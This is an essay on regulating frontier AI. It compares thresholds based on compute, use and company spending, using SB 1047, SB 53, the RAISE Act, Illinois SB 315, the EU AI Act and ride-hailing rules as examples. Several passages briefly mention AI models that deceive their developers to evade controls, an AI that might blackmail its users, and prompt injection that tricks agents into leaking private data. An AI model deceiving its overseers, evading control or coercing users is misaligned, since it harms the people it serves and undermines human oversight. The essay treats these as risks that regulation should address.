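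A weak rule on the second firm alone can make the product less safe than no rule. Suppose, for illustration, that without regulation the developer does 6 units of safety work and the medical software firm adds 4, for a total of 10. The regulator then requires the finished product to reach 9. Knowing that its customer must make up any shortfall, the developer cuts its own work to 3. The software firm raises its share to 6 and complies with the law, but the product's safety has dropped from 10 to 9. When the regulator sets well-chosen minimums for both firms, each can invest knowing that the other must contribute, and in some of the cases studied both firms also made more money.

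The essay's result is theoretical and isn't presented as a measurement of any existing law. A "weak" rule here is one that sets a minimum no higher than the safety the firms would have reached anyway, so the objection doesn't apply to a demanding rule on services. Colorado's new law, which puts light duties on services and almost none on model developers, is closer to the arrangement the essay warns against. The result supports regulating models and services together, which Ritchie and the Future of Life Institute also ask for.

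### California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting strict duties on model developers in 2024. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate passed it the next day (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

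The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale by a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

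Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. It had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

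The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, would have required developers to have outside auditors check their compliance every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

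Unlike the federal standards for cars, SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" and left them to write their own tests, because no agreed test existed. The tests could therefore have changed as methods improved, but developers couldn't have been sure in advance that they had done enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether the AI was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large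 system.

The complaint about small models was serious. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's duties fell on the developer and concerned critical harm. A bakery that used a covered model to take orders would have had no duties under the bill. Newsom wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not rejecting early regulation as such. He asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

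### The EU's two tiers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, didn't fit this scheme because it had no single purpose. Lenhart and colleagues recount that the European Parliament wanted disclosure duties for all foundation models, the member states' governments preferred a code of conduct, and the Commission suggested tiers. The final law has two tiers for models, in addition to its rules for high-risk uses.

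Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models have lighter documentation duties. Guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if its training took more operations.

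The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Open-source models in this tier are not exempt. The term "systemic risk" has confused people because it covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models. It excludes discrimination, for example, because much older software also causes it.

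All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

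The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of upper-tier models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Hugging Face break-in came just before the office's powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the office to be more active.

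Other rules of this kind have been hard to pass or keep in place. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the federal government has since rescinded it. California enacted a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which combines a compute threshold with a test of company revenue. Britain was still relying on voluntary commitments when Ritchie wrote.

### Counting the operations

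By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

An example model has 10^12 (one trillion) parameters and is trained on 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens. It is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token.

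6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but just under California's threshold of 10^26. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and software rewards good answers. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the state's count includes fine-tuning, so this stage counts toward the total. If it takes 15% more computing power, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. If it took only 10% more, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would stay below the threshold with nearly the same abilities.

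The design of the model matters even more. Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters, training it on the same data would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, and the model would fall below the EU's upper tier as well. Lenhart and colleagues warn that a threshold may encourage developers to get under it rather than make their models safer.

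Even so, a developer can do this sum before it spends any money on training. Few other measures of a model have that advantage.

### What the count misses

The case against compute thresholds grew stronger after Newsom's veto. Bommasani and colleagues list Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, among the most capable models of March 2025, alongside OpenAI's o3. If Alibaba had used as many tokens as the developer in the example, the formula would give about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about one thirty-fifth of California's. Bommasani and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a given level of performance now takes less computing power.

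Anderljung and colleagues expected efficiency to improve, but argued that the most capable models would still be the ones that used the most compute. That answers the objection only if the danger comes from having a more capable model than everyone else. For biological weapons, the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, enough to get a novice through the difficult steps, and cheaper models will reach it some time after expensive ones do. A threshold then gives time to strengthen other defences. Anderljung and colleagues concede that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating uses and protecting against attacks. Their disagreement with supporters of use-based regulation is therefore partly about how long the delay lasts, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

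The training count also leaves out computing power spent at run time. Reasoning models such as o3 and R1 work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better with more steps. Suppose one customer lets the model in the example answer at once, while another pays for it to work on a problem for hours. The second customer has a much more capable tool, but the training count is the same for both. A regulator can require developers to test a model with plenty of run-time computing power, and to test it again as people find better ways of using it. The training count can help decide who has to run these tests, but it can't replace them.

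Thresholds also go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in around 20 months. At that rate, a fixed threshold soon catches models that are no longer exceptional. That is a reason to raise it, but better training methods also make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula tied to test results, much as the law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

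SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the bill's threshold for training operations every year from 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold could have been adjusted only for changes in consumer prices. If computing power became cheaper, developers could therefore have trained larger models without coming under the bill. At half the price, for instance, a developer could have used about twice as many operations to train a model for just under $100 million.

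Since no single number works, Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in other fields of law.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Employers with 10 or fewer staff keep fewer injury records | At any time | Leading AI companies can have few staff |
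| Cost | Training compute | Clean-air permits for plants above a set tonnage of pollution | Before training, as an estimate | Misses efficient models and run-time computing |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | Limit on lead in children's products | After training | Few tests that everyone trusts |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers of open models may not know their users |

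The measures that come closest to capturing harm are also the last ones regulators get. A score on a hacking test can't trigger a duty to secure the model during training, because nobody has the score yet. It also matters who can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

They conclude that training compute should not be the only trigger, and works best as an easy first filter for finding models worth a closer look. Tests of dangerous abilities and evidence of wide use would then decide which duties apply. On this view it matters less that the trillion-parameter model can land on either side of 10^26, since crossing the line would lead to further examination without itself deciding the model's duties. Anderljung and colleagues add that a clear number helps small developers,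 because a university laboratory can see that it is exempt without needing a lawyer to argue that its model is harmless.

A threshold still misses a small model with a dangerous ability, and the EU has tried to allow for that. The Commission can also consider a model's test results, the size of its training data and its reach, for instance whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold, but only if somebody has examined the model closely enough to notice the risk.

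## The case for regulating the company

Companies are easier for a regulator to find than dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten firms in the United States that build the most advanced AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. They argue that the law should identify those firms and supervise how they operate, whichever models they are training.

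Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House as an adviser on AI, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They call their proposal exploratory. They would keep some rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role.

### Risks outside any single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a bad proxy for danger. They don't object to proxies in themselves, which the law uses all the time. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

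Compute has also become harder to count. Developers once spent about 99% of a model's training compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word. By 2025 observers estimated that later stages took 10 to 20%, and they expected that share to rise. Should the count include compute used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does every conversation count as training? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, should the law cover a successor that the developer trains with that design below the threshold? A legislature could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

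A trigger based directly on dangerous behaviour would avoid the proxy, but it would give companies a reason not to test for that behaviour. If a developer tested its model for deception and found some, the law's duties would then apply to it.

Their most distinctive argument concerns risks that don't come from a model's properties. A thief might steal a company's secret training method and sell it to a hostile government, which could then build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the models secure. Or the company might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent both. Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company might have a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive biology knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. An inspector who examined each separately might pass both and miss what they could do together.

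For example, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator of models would examine what OpenAI's two models could do, while a regulator of the company could also examine how OpenAI had isolated them during the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses are worse suited to these dangers. During training, before it has any customers, a model may acquire a tendency to deceive people, and customers have little means of detecting it later. It makes no sense to put the duty on users if the AI system might blackmail them.

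They also think that rules on uses are more burdensome than their supporters admit. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so loosely that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such paperwork also pushes decisions about AI up to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding to argue that a general-purpose technology brings most of its economic benefit when many people experiment with it.

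The Texas example is flawed because the employer they imagine is a small business, and by their own description the bill exempted small businesses that use AI. Better drafting can answer part of the objection, as in Colorado's new law, which excludes AI output that is only a trivial factor in a decision. Their point about deception is harder to answer, since a landlord could not find a hidden flaw in a rented model however the law was drafted.

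### A billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording with two definitions. The first defines the relevant research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making them able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. The second defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

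A company that spent $1.2 billion last year would fall under the law even if every model it trained was small. So would a company that spent $300 million last year but has budgeted $1.1 billion for this one, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait for the accounts. The spending threshold is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or accept either measure.

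Measuring spending makes some of the counting questions easier. Failed runs and artificial data both cost money, so both count. But a company like Google would have to decide how much of its spending on chips and engineers belongs to AI research rather than to search or advertising, and what price to put on chips it makes for itself. The wording also depends on a company's aims, which an outsider can't learn from its balance sheet.

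Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company by comparing a drug with a bank account. Once a drug company has shipped a pill, little that the company does afterwards can make that pill riskier, so American law approves drugs one by one. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank. They consider AI more like banking because an AI service used by hundreds of millions of people depends every day on how its operator defends it against attacks, such as text on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing its user's private information. A dangerous flaw can also spread within the company if staff use a faulty model to build or monitor the next one.

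The comparison with ride-hailing fits a model that runs on the developer's own servers. An open-weight model is more like a pill, so the argument for checking it before release is as strong as it is for drugs.

Supervising the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty to report on every new one soon leads to disputes over which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. It would also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

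They take no position on how strict the duties should be. The lightest rules would require companies to publish information about their riskiest work. The strictest would have the government supervise AI laboratories as it does nuclear power plants, with licences and continuous inspection. Rules in between might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire outside auditors before risky decisions.

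They also leave much to other laws. The proposal doesn't cover narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Criminal law already deals with identity fraud and sexual images of children, and they accept that other uses of AI may need new laws.

### California's permit for ride-hailing companies

California chose to regulate the company in 2013, when its Public Utilities Commission had to decide how to classify Uber and Lyft. Under state law, cities and counties regulated taxis, while the commission regulated limousines and other cars that passengers book in advance. The commission's staff had ordered Uber, Lyft and their rival SideCar to stop operating without authority, and had issued citations of $20,000. The commission opened a formal inquiry in December 2012 and, while it deliberated, reached settlements that let the three companies keep operating.

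The companies' main defence was that they were in the technology business. Uber argued that it was not a passenger carrier, that California had recently exempted internet-based services from the commission's control, and that federal policy protected online information services. SideCar called itself a technology platform for ridesharing, which state law exempted. Lyft objected less, asking the commission to regulate only for safety. Luxor Cab, a taxi company, argued that a new way to summon a car doesn't change the business. The California Highway Patrol rejected the claim that passengers were merely making donations, saying the drivers intended to carry people for hire.

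In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the California Public Utilities Commission found that neither federal telecommunications law nor the state's internet exemption protected ride-hailing companies from regulation, because they carried passengers for compensation. It created the category of transportation network company for any organisation, whatever its legal form, that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their personal cars for prearranged, paid rides. It required the company, but not the individual drivers, to hold a permit.

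To keep the permit, a company had to follow 28 rules, most of which made it responsible for checking other people:

- **Drivers:** The company had to run a national criminal background check on every driver and check their driving record. Drivers had to be at least 21. The company also had to train them and suspend anyone a passenger reported for drink or drugs while it investigated.
- **Cars:** Each car had to pass a 19-point inspection before its first ride and every year after that. The points included brakes, steering, tyres, lights and seat belts.
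- **Insurance:** The company had to carry $1 million of liability cover per incident while a driver was providing the service, whether or not the driver's own policy would pay.
- **Operations:** Drivers could not pick up people who hailed them on the street. Companies had to report to the commission every year and plan for passengers with disabilities.

The commission therefore supervised a handful of companies and left them to supervise the drivers. The car inspections also filled a gap, because federal design standards have little effect on a car that a driver bought third-hand. The arrangement's weakness was that safety depended on how well the companies checked drivers and cars, and some driver checks later failed.

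Uber made the same argument in Europe. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber's Spanish subsidiary over UberPop, a service that used non-professional drivers, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain*. If Uber was only an online intermediary, EU law limited how far governments could restrict it. In December 2017 the court ruled that Uber was providing a transport service, so each member state could regulate it as one.

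The court based its decision on how much Uber controlled. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and had some control over the quality of the cars and the conduct of the drivers, whom it could exclude. Without the app, the drivers would not have been offering rides. Two years later the court treated Airbnb as an online intermediary, partly because hosts set their own rents. A company's legal status depended on how far it ran the service, not on whether it called itself a technology firm.

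The California commission's definition had no minimum size, so a start-up with ten drivers needed a permit just as Uber did. A car crash can hurt people whatever the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, by contrast, deliberately leave small firms out of their AI proposal because they think the distinctive dangers come from the most expensive research.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI that depends partly on the size of the company. The first was California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

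Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but wanted changes, objecting that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she first signed covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, as a legal alert on Mondaq explains. Although cumulative, this spending test was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea than the California revenue test that replaced it in the amended Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

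Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws have nearly identical definitions.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same two thresholds | Same two thresholds |
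| Main duties of large companies | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; file a disclosure with the state | California's duties, plus a yearly outside audit and a disclosure statement |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
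| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), for example, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

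Much of the framework concerns the company's conduct. The company must describe how it protects unreleased models from theft, including by its own staff, how its internal governance makes sure people follow the framework, and how it manages risks when it uses a model internally. About every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks. It can't punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous way to report one inside the company. These duties come close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted.

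Each company writes its own safety framework, and California can fine it for not following the framework but doesn't decide how safe is safe enough. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The ride-hailing rules were much more specific, because everyone knew what working brakes were and a mechanic could check them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, John Bailey defends the lighter approach for AI. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

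That defence is reasonable while nobody agrees on the tests, but it makes the law only as demanding as the companies' own promises. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million.

The reporting duty also has gaps. If a developer loses control of a model, California requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, the event causes catastrophic harm, or the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurred in a test designed to bring it out. Unless the Hugging Face break-in hurt someone, OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would depend on whether its models had deceived the company in this way.

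The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Large developers must also name their main owners in a yearly filing and share the state's cost of running the law.

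New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the AI industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York instead gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That department already supervises banks, the industry on which Ball and Ramakrishnan modelled their proposal.

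### The compute threshold inside the company rule

None of the three laws is purely company-based, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated laws combining the two triggers and thought they could be a sensible step towards a purely company-based one, but warned that they keep some of the faults of a compute threshold.

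The following invented companies show the difference between California's law and a trigger of $1 billion in research spending.

| Invented company | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue last year | AI research spending last year | California's law | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | $6 billion | All duties | Covered |
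| Laboratory with investors but no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Large company with efficient methods | 9 × 10^25 | $4 billion | $3 billion | No duties | Covered |
| Small company with a capable model | 3 × 10^24 | $20 million | $40 million | No duties | Not covered |

A laboratory without a product may be training one of the most powerful models in the world, yet it doesn't have to write a safety framework because it hasn't sold anything. It must still publish basic facts about a model it releases, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so the state can't use them if the laboratory ignores these duties. Illinois's penalties have the same limit.

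The company with efficient methods has billions in revenue but escapes regulation entirely because its model falls just below California's compute threshold. This is the trillion-parameter model from the discussion of compute thresholds.

The threshold also matters inside a covered company, whose framework has to cover only its frontier models. A small reasoning model like o1-mini could be left out even if a larger model made its developer a covered company. California's whistleblower protection is broader and includes dangers from any of the developer's foundation models. An employee who thinks a small model could help someone build a weapon is therefore legally protected when reporting it, even if the company's published framework doesn't mention the model.

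SB 53 also still depends on deciding what counts as a new model. A company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as a substantial change and explains them in its framework.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The department can only recommend, so any change to the threshold needs a new law. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress also defines large frontier developers by revenue above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

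### Small firms with capable models

The last company in the table illustrates the most obvious objection to company-based regulation. If it becomes cheap to build a model that can help with a biological weapon, a company with $40 million to spend could release one to everyone, and neither California's law nor a $1 billion trigger would apply.

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this risk too. If only a few firms behind the frontier had a dangerous capability, a separate company rule might cover them. If the capability spread widely, governments could restrict who may possess or use such models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international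 cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

They still think the company rule would be necessary, because the leading firms would pose risks of their own and would be the first to encounter new ones. That seems right, but it means company-based regulation works mainly as an early warning and, like a compute threshold, gives regulators time only until cheaper models catch up.

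Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition puts needless duties on relatively harmless models. A company rule handles at least one version of the problem better than a model rule does. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the capable small model that Bommasani and colleagues cite, fell far below any compute threshold, but a spending trigger would count Alibaba's whole research budget.

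### Companies that restructure

A company could also try to avoid the trigger by splitting itself up. If four subsidiaries each spent $400 million on AI research, none would reach $1 billion, though together they would spend $1.6 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control, and labour law can treat linked companies as one employer. They also expect any such attempt to be obvious because there are only a few firms at the frontier.

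The state laws already include part of this answer. California and Illinois add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, counting any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large, but the laws don't add the revenue of an investor that puts billions into a laboratory without controlling it.

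California's compute test is less careful. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another then improves it with 3 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but a literal reading of the definition covers neither subsidiary. A court might well treat them as one, but Illinois avoided the doubt in its own law by defining "person" to include a group acting in concert.

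Ride-hailing companies tried to avoid regulation by describing their business as software. California's Public Utilities Commission stopped this by defining the regulated category by what a company did. A rule that applies only above a certain level of AI research spending lacks that protection, because a company could classify the research as something else. Regulators would therefore need access to its accounts.

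### Services built by someone else

The recruitment-software firm from the hiring example rents a frontier model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Even if it fine-tunes the model, it is not a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because it used far fewer than 10^26 operations itself. The employer has no duties under the law either. The model's developer does have duties, but they concern catastrophic risk, which doesn't include unfair rejections, so the law doesn't help an applicant whom the tool wrongly marks down.

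This follows from the laws' purpose, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave the applicant to other rules. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) objects that the debate concentrates on the leading developers. She considers the risks in the industries that use AI just as important, and argues that nobody should expect frontier developers to manage them alone.

The ride-hailing record supports her on this point, because California licensed the company that ran the service. Uber chose the drivers, set the fares and could remove a dangerous driver the same day. OpenAI has similar control over ChatGPT, but much less over a hiring tool that another firm builds on a model rented from OpenAI. Under the test in the Elite Taxi case, the recruitment firm and the employer control the hiring service far more than OpenAI does.

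SB 53 and its two successors therefore regulate the equivalent of a carmaker as an organisation. The closest AI counterpart to California's 2013 permit is the EU's duties for the provider of a high-risk system, which in this example is the recruitment firm. Even those duties are looser than the permit, since the firm doesn't have to vet the employers who use its tool as Uber had to vet its drivers.

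## Where harm arises and who can prevent it

Supporters of use-based regulation typically worry about a hiring tool that wrongly rejects an applicant, supporters of model-based regulation about a dangerous ability that appears in every product built on a model, and supporters of company-based regulation about a laboratory that loses control of its own work. If most harm begins in one of these places, that is a good reason to put the law's duties there. Ride-hailing offers some evidence, because researchers have spent years measuring how Uber and Lyft affected roads and the people on them.

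### Traffic jams and road deaths

Inspecting a car can reveal worn brakes, but not that there are too many cars on the street at six in the evening.

Erhardt, Roy and colleagues studied this problem in San Francisco in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019). They had no trip records from the companies, so for six weeks in autumn 2016 they used a program to record, every few seconds, where the apps of the two largest services showed free cars. When a car vanished from the app, they inferred that it had picked up a passenger, and when it reappeared, that the passenger had got out. They then compared road speeds in 2016 with speeds in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, on about 1,450 stretches of road at five times of day.

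San Francisco had also grown in those six years, adding about 9% more residents and 29% more jobs, which would have slowed traffic anyway. To separate the two causes, the researchers used the city's travel model, a simulation of how people in the Bay Area get around that dated from before ride-hailing. They gave it the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to estimate what traffic would have been like that year without Uber and Lyft.

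Delay is how much longer a journey takes than it would on a clear road. On an average weekday it rose by 62%, from about 65,000 vehicle-hours to 105,000. Without ride-hailing it would have risen by 22%, to about 79,000, so ride-hailing accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Every three ride-hailing cars replaced only about one other car, because many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers also added to delay. A stop on a major road disrupted the kerb lane for almost two and a half minutes, though a passenger needs only about one minute to get in or out.

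Uber's representatives suggested that delivery vans or tourists might be to blame for the added delay in San Francisco. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that tourism was far too small a factor, but they had no data on delivery vans and couldn't rule them out. Delay grew more than expected on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing, and any other explanation would have to account for that pattern. San Francisco is dense and has good public transport, so the figures may not apply to Houston.

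Researchers disagree more about road deaths. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) compared the change in fatal crashes after Uber or Lyft launched in an American city with the change over the same period in cities that had no service yet, allowing each city its own long-term trend. Deaths rose by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. The likely reason is more driving. Drivers circulate between fares, some passengers switch from the bus, and new car registrations also rose by about 3%. Drunk-driving deaths did not fall.

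Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argued that a launch date is a poor measure of how many people use the service. They obtained monthly trip counts from Uber for almost every US census tract (about 4,000 people each), excluding New York and Seattle, and found that the launch date explained less than 3% of the variation in use. When they used the launch-date method, some estimates were positive and others negative, and none was statistically significant. Using trip counts, they found that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%, saving an estimated 494 lives in 2019. The effect disappeared during the day, when few people drive home drunk, as expected if ride-hailing saves lives by reducing drunk driving.

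A later version of their paper raised the estimate for all traffic deaths in areas where ride-hailing operates to 5.2%, according to Hall, or 5.4%, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). Uber's staff made the final decision on which data to release, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

British Columbia kept ride-hailing out until January 2020 to protect its taxi industry. Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024), in *VancUber*, compared Vancouver with a weighted mix of other cities whose earlier record matched its own. They found no statistically significant effect on congestion or traffic deaths, but the plausible effects on deaths ranged from a 31% fall to a near tripling, too wide a range to show whether ride-hailing made the roads safer or more dangerous. They also reviewed 56 articles and found that the average effect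 on each outcome was close to zero, though effects varied widely from place to place.

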